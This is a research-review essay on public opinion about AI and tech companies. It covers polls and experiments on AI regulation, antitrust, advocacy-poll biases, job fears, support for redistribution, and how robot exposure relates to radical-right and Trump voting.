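The main experiment was a conjoint in which each person compared nine pairs of randomly varied proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety, came from either government or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gap was 17 points in the US and 22 in the UK, but only 3 in India and 1 in China. It was larger among people who saw AI as risky.

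Who wrote the rules mattered much less. Government proposals had an advantage of only 3 points over proposals from technology firms, both overall and in the US. In the workplace, where anger should be greatest according to the revolt view, people had no clear preference between the two. If Americans' strongest feeling about AI were anger at its owners, proposals written by those owners should have had very little support. One reason the gap was so small may be that most Americans also lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

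People with low trust in tech firms preferred government rules more strongly than people with high trust, though even the trusting group leaned slightly towards government. So distrust may affect whom people want in charge more than whether they want rules at all.

Well-off people cared more than others about keeping companies out of rule-making. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The first group's preference for government over firms as the rule-maker was about 9 points stronger, and its preference for safety was about 9 points weaker. Populist candidates who want working-class votes might therefore do better to talk about safety than to attack AI companies.

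### Party and policy in Germany

A German study finds a larger role for politics. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people using a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows connect answers that help predict each other. Researchers can fix one answer in the network and see how the likely answers to other questions change.

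Ninety percent of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. Support was 94% among people who intended to vote for left-wing parties, 88% among right-wing voters, and 84% among everyone else, including non-voters. Voting intention accounted for 13% of the variation in support. Opinion of the European Union's planned AI rules was the best predictor, accounting for 33%. Of those who thought the rules were not strict enough, 93% wanted legal requirements, compared with 73% of those who thought them too strict. But the two questions come close to measuring the same opinion, so the link between them doesn't explain much.

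The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A six-point gap between left and right is small when both sides are near 90%, and party loyalty differs from opinions about income equality. Party could matter because voters follow their politicians' positions on AI, even if their economic views have little effect on their support. The German researchers also found that voting intention helped predict support among people who saw AI at least partly as a risk, but not among those who saw it at least partly as an opportunity.

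The study by Cremaschi and colleagues has no measure of trust in tech firms, so it can't show whether distrust matters. It also can't show whether opinions about AI change votes, because the researchers set up the network so that politics could influence attitudes to AI but not the reverse.

### Did AI raise support for regulating tech companies?

Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked whether the government should regulate major technology companies more, less or about as much as it does now. The share wanting more regulation was 51% in May 2018, 47% in June 2020 and 56% in April 2021. It fell to 44% in 2022, according to Editor & Publisher's *Support for more regulation of tech companies has declined in U.S*. By February 2024 it was back at 51%, as Pew reported in *Americans’ Views of Technology Companies* (2024). Support rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but only to its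 2018 level.

Much of the earlier change came from partisans moving in opposite directions. Between 2018 and 2020, support for more regulation rose from 42% to 53% among conservative Republicans and fell from 65% to 52% among liberal Democrats, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Republicans And Democrats Believe Government Should Do More To Regulate Big Tech*. Conservatives were then accusing social media companies of censoring them. In early 2021, the main platforms suspended Trump's accounts and Joe Biden became president. That April, Pew's *56% of Americans support more regulation of major technology companies* (2021) reported a large increase in support among liberal Democrats. A year later, the share of conservative Republicans who wanted less regulation had risen from 11% to 36%, according to Techlife's account of Pew's figures.

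Those Republicans had probably not come to trust the platforms. Engadget (2022) reported that 77% of Americans still believed social media sites censored political opinions, even as support for more regulation fell by 12 points. Resentment of the companies can therefore persist while support for regulation falls. The most likely reason for the fall is that conservatives did not want a Democratic administration to do the regulating. That explanation fits AI in 2026 less well, because Democrats are now somewhat more supportive of rules even though a Republican president would enforce them. Trump's closeness to the industry may explain their support.

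Demand for rules on AI itself has grown faster. A YouGov poll listed in Public Citizen's memo found that 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry in September 2024, up 15 points in about a year. Of the 40 industries in the poll, AI was the one Americans most wanted to regulate. Since Pew's series was flat, this rise suggests that people were worried about AI in particular and had not become more hostile to tech companies in general.

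Pew's February 2024 survey came too early to capture the backlash over data centers. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a swing toward seeing Big Tech, rather than big government, as the greater threat to the country. Chris Anderson, one of its pollsters, linked the change to AI. That is a reasonable guess, but the swing could also reflect tech executives' alliance with Trump.

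### Support for antitrust

People angry at tech companies have more reason to want antitrust action than safety rules, because antitrust targets the companies' power directly. Most of the public appears to support it. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* reports a July 2026 YouGov poll of 1,275 adults, in which 71% said big tech companies had too much power and 2% said too little. Sixty-eight percent supported using existing antitrust laws against them, with 3% opposed, and 67% wanted stronger laws, with 4% opposed.

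The Little Tech Association, a new lobby group for smaller technology companies that wants checks on the power of larger ones, commissioned the poll. Its founding members include the startup investor Y Combinator and the review site Yelp. About 29% of respondents took neither side on each antitrust question, and many of them may not have heard the arguments yet, which makes the 3% opposition less impressive. Most of those who had recently used AI reported a good experience, but fewer than one in five of all respondents trusted Big Tech to manage its development.

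Groups that represent large tech companies have commissioned polls with very different results. The main ones are TechNet's *National Tech Attitudes Survey* (2025) and NetChoice's *April 2026 Antitrust Survey* (2026), both conducted by Echelon Insights.

| Source and date | What respondents judged | For | Against | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, July 2026 | Using existing antitrust laws against tech companies | 68% | 3% | About 29% |
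| TechNet, April 2025 | Breaking up large businesses or preventing mergers | 51% | 28% | 21% |
| TechNet, April 2025 | Continuing Biden's efforts to break up tech companies, or letting them grow and improve their products | 25% | 54% | 20% |
| NetChoice, April 2026 | European-style rules, if you might lose convenient features | 25% | 56% | 18% |

TechNet concluded that support for antitrust "plummets when it comes to American tech companies". But its second question also named Biden and offered better products as the alternative, so the results can't show which change lowered support. The party figures suggest that Biden's name had a large effect. Republicans and Democrats supported antitrust almost equally on the general question (51% and 53%), but 9% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats chose the antitrust option when the question named Biden.

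Two questions in the NetChoice survey come closer to testing whether people want to punish tech companies specifically. Only 24% thought it was a good use of taxpayers' money for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, to appeal after losing its case against Meta, while 40% approved of its lawsuit to stop a merger between two brands of construction glue. The comparison isn't fair, because the first question stressed that Meta had won in court and the second said that the merger could raise prices. Still, it suggests that people can be more supportive of a case that addresses a concrete harm to consumers than of one against an unpopular company.

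Few voters consider antitrust urgent. In NetChoice's poll, 2% put breaking up large tech companies among their top one or two priorities. TechNet asked people to say in their own words what the government's main priority for the tech industry should be, which makes it harder for a pollster to lead them. Consumer protection, safety and privacy came first at 27%, followed by AI concerns and support for innovation at 14% each, while antitrust got 4%. TechNet's poll was in April 2025, before most of the backlash, but its result fits the narrow view well.

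### How far to trust advocacy polls

Campaigners can overstate public opposition to AI, as Public Citizen did in an April 2026 memo. The memo claims that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", but the polls it lists show support for developing AI slowly and safely, which is different from opposing it. In one, by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. In another, by Ipsos, 66% thought AI development needed to slow down, but 76% felt that people had to keep up with it.

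Some of the questions also give respondents a reason to agree. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, 75% preferred "a careful, controlled approach" that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries over a race to build extremely powerful AI first. Tech Oversight's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2025) is cruder. It listed higher energy bills, pollution and wasted taxpayer money before asking whether Big Tech should pay the true cost of data centers.

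A subtler problem is agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. In a 2025 poll by the industry group TechNet, 62% agreed that breaking up tech companies would put them at a disadvantage against Chinese rivals. A year later, NetChoice, another industry group, asked whether breakups would help the US in the AI race with China, hurt it or make no difference, and only 38% said they would hurt. Opinion may have changed in between, but the extra options probably explain much of the gap. Lundgren and Tallberg's question about whether AI requires regulation also used the agree-or-disagree format, so their averages may be somewhat too high. Their conjoint experiment avoids this problem because people had to choose between two proposals.

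Most advocacy polls also omit a policy's drawbacks. One exception in Public Citizen's memo is a 2025 Gallup poll, in which 80% of respondents and 79% of Republicans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. This is the best evidence in the memo, but slower AI development is an abstract drawback, and many respondents may have considered it a benefit. Support might be lower if the rules meant a higher bill or the loss of a service people use.

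Even so, public support for AI rules appears to be real. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls that each used different wording. The share who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down varied with the wording, from 55% to 77%, but was a majority in every poll. State AI laws also had majority support when a question presented both sides. In a poll for the Tech Oversight Project, 57% wanted states to be able to make their own rules, while 24% preferred to stop them so that companies would not face a patchwork of laws, according to *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (Axios, 2026).

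The most believable results in these polls are the ones their sponsors would not have wanted. TechNet found that more voters supported antitrust in general than opposed it. In September 2026, a new group founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that voters of both parties wanted the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. That question flattered respondents, and few were likely to choose the billionaires. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about, a result that a group founded to make AI a political issue had no reason to exaggerate.

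## Experiments on job fears and support for redistribution

Most experiments that make people worry more about losing jobs to machines find little or no increase in support for redistribution. In the main exception, researchers told American workers about the danger to their own occupation, but the average effect was small. These results weaken the revolt view, which relies mainly on fear for jobs, but they don't refute it, because the experiments changed people's beliefs about jobs without changing their opinions of the people who own AI.

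### News about a worker's own job

*The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2023) provides the best evidence that job fears matter. In March and April 2022, Golin and Rauh surveyed 4,284 American workers and jobseekers aged 24 to 54. Each person first estimated their chance of losing their job (or failing to find one) within ten years because of automation, robots or AI. The average answer was 35%. A random half then saw an average estimate for their own occupation, while the other half saw nothing.

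The estimate came from a May 2020 survey that had asked other workers the same question, so it was not really a forecast. Golin and Rauh told some people that it came from expert economists at the University of Oxford and others that it was the opinion of people in similar jobs, but the label made no clear difference. The same number could worry or reassure people, depending on what they had guessed. A cook who had guessed 10% and then read 45% would become more worried, while one who had guessed 80% might be relieved.

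The main outcome was an index of support for redistribution that combined six answers, including preferred tax rates, unemployment benefits and the size of a universal basic income (UBI, a regular payment to everyone). The results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. On a question that divides the public evenly, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move about 4 in 100 people to the other side.

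News that was 100 percentage points worse than a worker's own guess raised support for redistribution by 0.22 standard deviations, with a 95% range of 0.01 to 0.43. But hardly anyone got news that bad, and the number people saw was on average only about two points worse than their guess. Seeing any number also seemed to raise support slightly. Together, the two effects imply that informing everyone raised average support by about 0.06 standard deviations, equivalent to a shift of two or three people in 100 on an evenly divided question.

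The effects were larger for the small group whose news was at least 50 points worse than their guess. They wanted an average income tax rate about 4 points higher than similar workers who saw nothing. Their preferred UBI roughly doubled, but Golin and Rauh measured the payment on a logarithmic scale, which gives great weight to anyone who moves from zero to a positive amount. The same increase would appear if 11 people in 100 switched from wanting no UBI to wanting $1,000 a month and nobody else changed their mind.

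The study also shows that an ordinary survey could greatly overstate how much fear of automation raises support for redistribution. Among workers who saw no estimate, those with no fear of automation wanted an average income tax rate below 15%, and those certain of losing their jobs wanted about 33%. Yet news that was worse by the same 100 points raised the preferred rate by only 1.9 points, about a tenth of that gap. Even after adjustment for earnings, education, occupation, personality and other traits, the most fearful workers scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on the redistribution index than the least fearful, four times the experimental effect.

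Workers may not have fully believed what they read, which could explain part of this difference. If they moved their own estimates only a quarter of the way towards the new number, the effect of fear itself would be about as large as the adjusted gap. Another possible explanation is that some people pick high numbers on any survey scale, whether the question is about risk or tax rates. That would create a correlation even if fear had no effect.

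Fear also affected workers' plans. Those who received very bad news became 9 points more likely to say they would join or stay in a union, but no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. Joining a union could support anti-corporate politics, though workers who state this intention in a survey may not act on it. Worse news also made people slightly more inclined not to vote, which would not help candidates who run against large companies. It had no clear effect on which party they preferred.

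Golin and Rauh found no significant effect on an index of populist attitudes. This isn't strong evidence about anger at the rich, because people scored as more populist if they placed themselves on the right and less populist if they thought inequality was a problem. Agreement with the statement "I am anti-elite" rose with worse news, but chance could explain the pattern.

### Stories about other people's jobs

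Experiments that tell people about job losses in general have found even less. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022), a Bocconi University working paper, reports an experiment from August and September 2022 in which 2,977 Americans read a news-style article about a food manufacturer laying off 20% of its workers. One group's article gave no reason for the layoffs, and a second group's said that machines would replace the workers. A third group read the second version after learning how well the US government ranked for effectiveness. Naming machines as the cause had no clear effect on support for any of three sets of policies.

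The table compares these results with Golin and Rauh's. The ranges come from each study's reported standard errors or test statistics. The two studies' indices cover different policies.

| Study | What changed | Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golin and Rauh | News 100 points worse than own guess | Taxes, UBI and unemployment benefits | +0.22 | 0.01 to 0.43 |
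| Golin and Rauh | News 100 points worse than own guess | Spending on training and income support | +0.22 | −0.02 to 0.46 |
| Ladreit | Article blames machines | Retraining and financial help | 0.00 | −0.08 to 0.08 |
| Ladreit | Article blames machines | Taxing and regulating firms | +0.03 | −0.04 to 0.11 |
| Ladreit | Article blames machines | Tariffs and limits on immigration | −0.03 | −0.12 to 0.05 |

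The result for taxing and regulating firms is the most relevant to the backlash, because Ladreit interpreted support for those policies as a wish to punish companies. If replacing people with machines turned the public against companies, that support should have risen. Ladreit designed the study to detect effects of 0.13 standard deviations or more, so a small increase is still possible.

However, everyone in the study read about layoffs, so it shows whether people react more strongly to layoffs caused by automation than to layoffs with no stated cause. It can't show whether layoffs themselves increase demand for help. About three-quarters of those who read the version with no stated cause already supported retraining and financial aid, which left little room for an increase. Support for taxes and regulation was lower, so it had more room to rise.

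The two studies' results are also closer than their headlines suggest. Golin and Rauh's average effect of about 0.06 is within Ladreit's range for retraining and financial help. Both results are compatible with job fears having a small effect on the average person and a larger one on the few people who get a shock about their own job.

### Warnings from politicians

A campaign would not only report layoffs but also tell voters what to conclude from them. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested such messages on 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Respondents read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician, or no statement. The pessimistic politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers from automation and AI.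 Respondents had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue the survey, so inattention is unlikely to explain weak results.

Among people who read no statement, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. Both changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

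By contrast, all three statements slightly increased support for specific redistributive policies, by similar amounts. Respondents could choose as many policies as they liked from a list of nine, and Battiston and colleagues counted minimum wages, UBI, higher unemployment benefits and lower taxes on labor as redistribution. The statements had a similar but weaker effect on support for regulating or breaking up big tech companies.

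The increase also followed good news, so fear can't be the reason for it. Perhaps reading anything about AI made people take the issue more seriously and tick more boxes. This may be why Battiston and colleagues conclude that the statements did not create more demand for redistribution, even though they found small increases. Support for a tax on companies that use robots, however, was clearly higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

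To see whether people would act on their views, Battiston and colleagues offered them a choice of petitions on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, and about 3% did. The pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign, and the other two reduced willingness by 3 to 3.5 points. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups. Donald Trump had won the US election and the German government had fallen in the meantime, which may have overshadowed the effect of a single statement.

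Telling people that AI will soon cause job losses doesn't seem to increase their support for redistribution. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment on 2,440 US adults, some of whom read that advanced AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The study's abstract, which National Affairs reproduced, reports that the earlier dates did not generally increase concern or support for UBI, job retraining or limits on automation. Reading any of the three forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment caused by technology but did not change their policy views. This result also counts against the narrow view, which predicts that worried people will at least want limits.

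### Fairness and blame

These effects are weak partly because many people think companies are entitled to automate. Ladreit asked respondents whether firms are justified in replacing people with machines that do better work at lower cost, or whether there should be limits on how many jobs machines replace. Among people who read about layoffs without a stated cause, 36% said firms are justified. Telling people that machines caused the layoffs raised that share by 4 points and had no effect on whether they thought it was unfair for the workers to lose their jobs.

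So automation may seem a better excuse for layoffs than whatever people imagine when they get no explanation, which might be bad management or a factory moving abroad. Ladreit notes that in an earlier experiment by Di Tella and Rodrik, stories about jobs lost to foreign trade produced strong demand for protection against imports, while stories about automation had relatively small effects. People may find it easier to blame a foreign competitor than a machine.

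But people can accept automation and still want companies to help the workers it displaces. In Ladreit's group with no stated cause, 84% said that firms probably or definitely had a responsibility to help them, and just over 70% said the same of the government. Believing that employers owe something to workers they lay off is a much smaller commitment than supporting a tax on everyone with a great fortune.

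Judgments about fairness can also change. Golin and Rauh cite a 2021 experiment by Jeffrey in which drawing attention to fairness when discussing automation increased support for redistribution. If so, Sanders and Khanna may do better by arguing that the gains from AI are undeserved than by warning about how many jobs it will take. But people can think a company acted unfairly without wanting the government to respond. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) treats the two as separate outcomes in a survey experiment about the costs and benefits of automation in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US.

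People also tend to think that automation will affect other people's jobs rather than their own. Ladreit's article made readers more pessimistic about technology's effect on American workers in general, but not about its effect on their own job or career. Battiston and colleagues' statements didn't make people more afraid for their own jobs either. Quinnipiac found the same gap in 2026, when far more people expected AI to reduce jobs overall than feared for their own. To close the gap, a campaign would have to persuade workers that they are personally at risk, as Golin and Rauh's estimates did for some.

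### People who expect to gain

Using AI can make people more favorable to both AI and social spending. In July 2023, for *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia asked 1,041 working-age adults in the UK to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge two opposing arguments and answer questions about a difficult text. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and required the rest to work without it. All the participants already had a ChatGPT account, but only 30% used it at least once a week.

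Using AI did not make people more afraid of losing their jobs, contrary to what Haslberger and colleagues had predicted. The ChatGPT group became 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, both for themselves and in general. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it.

Yet the same people were more likely to say that the government should provide training for everyone who wants it, and they placed themselves further to the left. Their support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs also seemed to increase, but those results were of borderline statistical significance. None of the three questions covered who should pay. Using AI reduced demand for rules and increased demand for social spending, the reverse of what the narrow view predicts. Neither fear nor anger at AI companies seems to have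 caused these changes.

Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who expect to benefit from AI may still want to protect others who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. This is plausible, but they didn't register the explanation before the experiment, and participants' written answers don't fit it well. When asked what mattered most about AI and the labor market, the ChatGPT group wrote slightly less than the other group about job losses and government help, and slightly more about AI's limitations. People who had just become more concerned about displaced workers would probably have mentioned them more often.

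The results also differed between men and women. Support for government training rose by 0.3 points on a five-point scale among men but did not change among women. Support for unemployment benefits rose by about 0.3 points among men but fell by about as much among women. Because the sample had too many men, the small overall increase for benefits might disappear in the general population. Haslberger and colleagues found that weighting the sample to correct for such imbalances didn't affect their main results, and the increase in support for training is the most reliable of them.

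Expecting to gain from AI could also reduce people's support for redistribution. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (Lall 2026) finds that workers in Western Europe whose occupations have high AI exposure, meaning that AI could do or assist with many of their tasks, are less supportive of redistribution and left-wing parties and more supportive of the mainstream right. Lall attributes this to workers expecting AI to raise their productivity and earnings by more than it raises their risk of unemployment. People who expect to earn more have less reason to want higher taxes on high earners.

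Lall combines experiments with observational data, but people are not randomly assigned to occupations. Many exposed workers have office jobs, and those with high salaries have other reasons to oppose redistribution. In a simple US comparison, however, geography could make AI exposure appear to move people to the left. Brookings (2026) found that 62 of the 100 counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, and attributed this to where different occupations are concentrated. European studies also disagree on the political effects, as *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* links exposure to more support for the radical right and Lall links it to less.

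An earlier version of Lall's paper, *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (August 2025), reported the same pattern, so the finding does not depend on what happened in 2026. However, the expected-gain explanation depends on workers continuing to expect gains. If exposed workers now see colleagues lose their jobs, or find that their employer keeps the extra profit, their views on redistribution could change without any politician persuading them.

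### Why the results differ

Making the threat personal is probably not enough to build support for redistribution. Golin and Rauh's estimates had an effect, but Haslberger and colleagues describe experiments by Zhang in which both general and job-specific information about automation changed people's beliefs about the risks but not their policy preferences. Battiston and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of AI models doing the most common core task in their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

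Other studies also suggest that worried people would rather restrain the technology than redistribute income. In an experiment in Spain that Haslberger and colleagues cite, information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers. Ladreit describes an American experiment by Wu in which reading about automation made people want to restrict companies' use of new technology. This evidence favors the narrow view, although Ladreit and the UC Merced study found no increase in support for restrictions. A robot tax could fit either view, because it discourages automation and takes money from the owners of the machines.

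Golin and Rauh may have found an effect when others did not partly because of how they asked about policy. They asked for amounts, such as a tax rate or a monthly payment, so a person who already favored some redistribution could ask for more. Questions that only record whether someone supports a policy don't capture that change. However, the changes on most of Golin and Rauh's individual questions were too small to rule out chance.

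The difference between robots and AI probably explains less. Ladreit's article was about machines in a food factory, Haslberger and colleagues studied ChatGPT, and Golin and Rauh asked about robots and AI together. But Battiston and colleagues found that the public had similar expectations of both, with 61% predicting that industrial robots would reduce jobs and 66% predicting that AI would. The two differ in who is exposed, since factory robots mostly threaten manual workers, while generative AI reaches office workers who may expect to benefit from it.

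Losing work could affect support for redistribution much more than reading about automation does. Jeffrey and Matakos, whose work Ladreit discusses, found that information about automation and inequality had little effect on most Americans but seemed to increase support for redistribution among those who had lost work or been suspended from it during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ladreit did not find this among people who had ever been unemployed. If anything, blaming machines increased support for taxing firms only among those who had never been unemployed. Recent hardship may matter more than hardship long ago, but comparisons of subgroups often produce patterns by chance.

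The evidence is getting old. Golin and Rauh, Ladreit, Haslberger and colleagues, and Battiston and colleagues collected their data between March 2022 and January 2025, when AI models were much less capable and respondents were mostly imagining job losses that had not happened yet. If many workers now know somebody who has lost a job to AI, these experiments may understate the effect of fear, though one more warning may have less effect than it did then.

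A new Japanese experiment should provide a better test. In *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution*, Okubo and Wagner (2026) planned to show half of about 9,000 respondents an estimate of how many people in Japan have jobs highly exposed to AI. The main question is whether this increases support for reducing income differences between rich and poor, but they also ask about taxing high earners and regulating generative AI. The sample should be large enough to detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations, the size of Golin and Rauh's average effect. They plan to repeat the questions in early 2027 to see whether any effect lasts. As of August 2026, there were no results.

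### Anger at the owners of AI

None of these experiments varied what people knew about tech billionaires' wealth, conduct or political spending. They therefore leave out anger unrelated to a person's own job, such as the anger a retired teacher might feel about billionaires buying elections.

Experiments on inequality in general suggest that a message about unfair gains can increase support for redistribution. In *The Consequences of Inequality*, Lobeck and Støstad (2023) used short videos to test different arguments in two surveys of 6,731 Americans in total. A video about wages, productivity and the share of income going to the top 1% since 1980 raised support for redistribution, particularly among people on low incomes. Its viewers were also more likely to say that the video made them angry than people who watched videos about inequality's links to crime and trust.

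This gives the revolt view some support, but it doesn't show that anger caused the change. The video also taught people facts about wages and top incomes, which could have persuaded them without anger. Lobeck and Støstad's main video about crime and trust provoked less anger and still raised support for redistribution, though by a smaller amount. Attitudes toward the top 1% also may not carry over to the owners of AI companies, whose products many people use and like.

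Bottan and Preuss (2026) come closer to the question in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*. In June 2026, they registered an experiment with 1,500 planned participants. Half were to read that economists believe AI may increase the returns from owning assets such as businesses, software and data centers, and that richer households own most of these assets. The next questions were about wealth inequality and taxes on capital. The registration lists no results.

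Even a clear result would answer only part of the question. The text describes who is likely to gain from AI, but doesn't name any billionaires or accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Participants also see it after answering the questions about general redistribution and AI regulation, so it can't affect those answers. With about 750 people in each group, the study would reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.14 standard deviations or more, by the formula that Okubo and Wagner use. If the effect is as small as most of those in earlier experiments, Bottan and Preuss could easily miss it.

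A direct test would separate fear of job loss from blame of billionaires. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a report about jobs lost to AI, a report about AI billionaires' political spending, both reports or neither. They would then ask participants whether they support AI safety rules, taxes on AI companies and a wealth tax that also covers billionaires in other industries. Only the revolt view predicts that the report about billionaires would increase support for the general wealth tax. A fifth group could read about political spending by billionaires in another industry, such as retail or oil. If that report had the same effect, the anger would have little to do with AI.

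## Whether the anger moves voters left, right or neither way

Anger at technology has no fixed political direction. When robots spread through factories, the voters most exposed to them moved mainly to the right, although in the US Donald Trump barely mentioned robots. AI threatens different workers, and so far the left has made more use of anger at the owners of AI firms. But the left's best-known recent victories were probably due more to living costs and dislike of Trump than to technology, and conservatives have attacked AI firms without supporting redistribution.

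### Robots and the radical right in Europe

The most detailed evidence comes from 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. In *We Were the Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) compared regions where robots spread quickly with regions where they spread slowly. The data counted robots by country and industry but not by region, so the researchers estimated each region's robot growth from how many robots per worker each industry had added nationally and how many of the region's people had worked in that industry before the robots arrived.

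Suppose a country's car industry adds 200 robots per 100,000 car workers in a year, and other industries add none. A region with 10% of its workers in car making would score 20 robots per 100,000 workers, and a region with 2% would score 4. The real average was 7.6 a year.

These scores and votes could be linked for other reasons. Companies buy more robots when the economy is growing, for example, and growth also affects elections. Anelli and colleagues therefore predicted each country's robot adoption from adoption in the same industries in other countries. French politics has little influence on how many robots Italian car makers buy, so a link between Italian robots and French votes is more likely to reflect a change in technology that affected both countries. They also compared regions only within the same election, so a national scandal or recession could not explain the differences.

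Regions that were more exposed shifted towards nationalist and radical-right parties. Something else that car-making regions have in common could still explain the shift, but the method gives much stronger evidence than a simple correlation.

The researchers also estimated individuals' exposure to robots. A person's current job is a poor guide to this, because someone who loses a factory job to a robot and becomes a cleaner now has a job that robots can't easily do. So they used employment patterns from the early 1990s to estimate which jobs a person of a given age, sex, education and region would probably have had. They combined these estimates with measures of how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots.

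People at the 75th percentile of exposure to robot adoption were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the researchers worked. That gap is large compared with average support of about 5%, but the great majority of exposed people still voted for other parties. In the published version of the study, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), the link remained after adjusting for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalization.

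With individual scores, unlike regional ones, the effect of automation is hard to separate from the effects of age, sex and education. Within any one election, a person's score depends only on those three traits and region, so the 2019 version did not adjust for the three traits separately. Less educated men may prefer the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots, and some of that preference would then appear as an effect of automation.

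Fear of decline seems to matter more than hardship. Across 11 Western European countries, people in occupations at high risk of automation were about 4 points more likely to vote for the radical right than people in occupations with no risk, and 16 points less likely to vote for the main right-wing parties. The link between automation risk and radical-right voting was clearest among people who said they were coping on their income. Among people who were already struggling, those at higher risk were no more likely to vote for the radical right, and among those in the most difficulty, they were less likely to vote for the main left-wing parties. The surveys adjusted for income, education and similar traits but asked people only once, so they are weaker evidence of cause.

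### Did the left gain anything?

In Anelli and colleagues' 2019 results, left-wing parties as a whole gained nothing from exposure to robots, and the mainstream left may have lost votes, even though workers who fear automation might be expected to vote for parties that promise to compensate them. Anelli and colleagues also cite two studies in which workers in threatened occupations wanted the government to do more about inequality. Ladreit notes that the 2021 version found a gain for the radical left, but a significantly smaller one than for the radical right.

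Findings differ between studies. Gingrich (2019), in *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, pooled 20 waves of an international survey and found that workers exposed to technological change were more likely to vote for both the mainstream left and right-wing populists. Government compensation, such as early retirement benefits, made little difference. Where social spending and labor market rules had an effect, they increased both kinds of voting among these workers. So a government can't count on compensation to keep them from voting for right-wing populists.

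Anelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why the right gained more. Mainstream parties had moved closer together on welfare, and tight budgets made promises of compensation less believable. Unions had once tied factory workers to the left, but automation reduced the number of workers unions could easily reach. The radical right also promised protection and "taking back control" from impersonal forces, a message broad enough to cover trade, immigration and machines at once. Some of these parties proposed taxing companies that use robots, although their programs were not especially redistributive overall.

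### Robots and the 2016 US election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, applied a similar method to the United States. They scored local labor markets by the increase in robots per 1,000 workers between 2011 and 2015. Then they compared Trump's share of the two-party vote in 3,108 counties with Mitt Romney's share four years earlier.

The table shows how much more the Republican share rose in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. The ranges come from the study's standard errors.

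| Comparison | Extra Republican gain (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.0 |
| Adjusted for jobs, population, industry and trade | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Same adjustments, within states only | 0.4 | 0.0 to 0.7 |
| Within states, using each area's industries in 1980 | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.4 |

The last comparison uses where industries were located in 1980, because recent local shocks can't have affected that. Frey and colleagues also tried using robot adoption in ten European countries, which would rule out more coincidences. But in the strictest comparison, within states, European adoption predicted American exposure too weakly for the result to be useful.

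Effects of this size are small next to the average Republican gain of almost 6 points per county, but they can matter in a close election. The researchers calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency, if robot exposure had grown 95% less.

That result is fragile. Clinton's hypothetical margin in Pennsylvania is 0.01% of the vote, or about 600 votes, and Trump still wins the election if he keeps Pennsylvania. The calculation also relies on the estimate in the last row of the table. With the smaller estimate in the row above, Clinton gains only Michigan. The study supports the claim that robots helped Trump somewhat, but not a confident claim that they decided the election.

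Trump promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs and blamed their loss mostly on trade and immigration. So automation could move votes to the right without making anyone angry at the machines or the companies that owned them. The robot studies are therefore a limited guide to the backlash against AI, in which many people know whom they blame.

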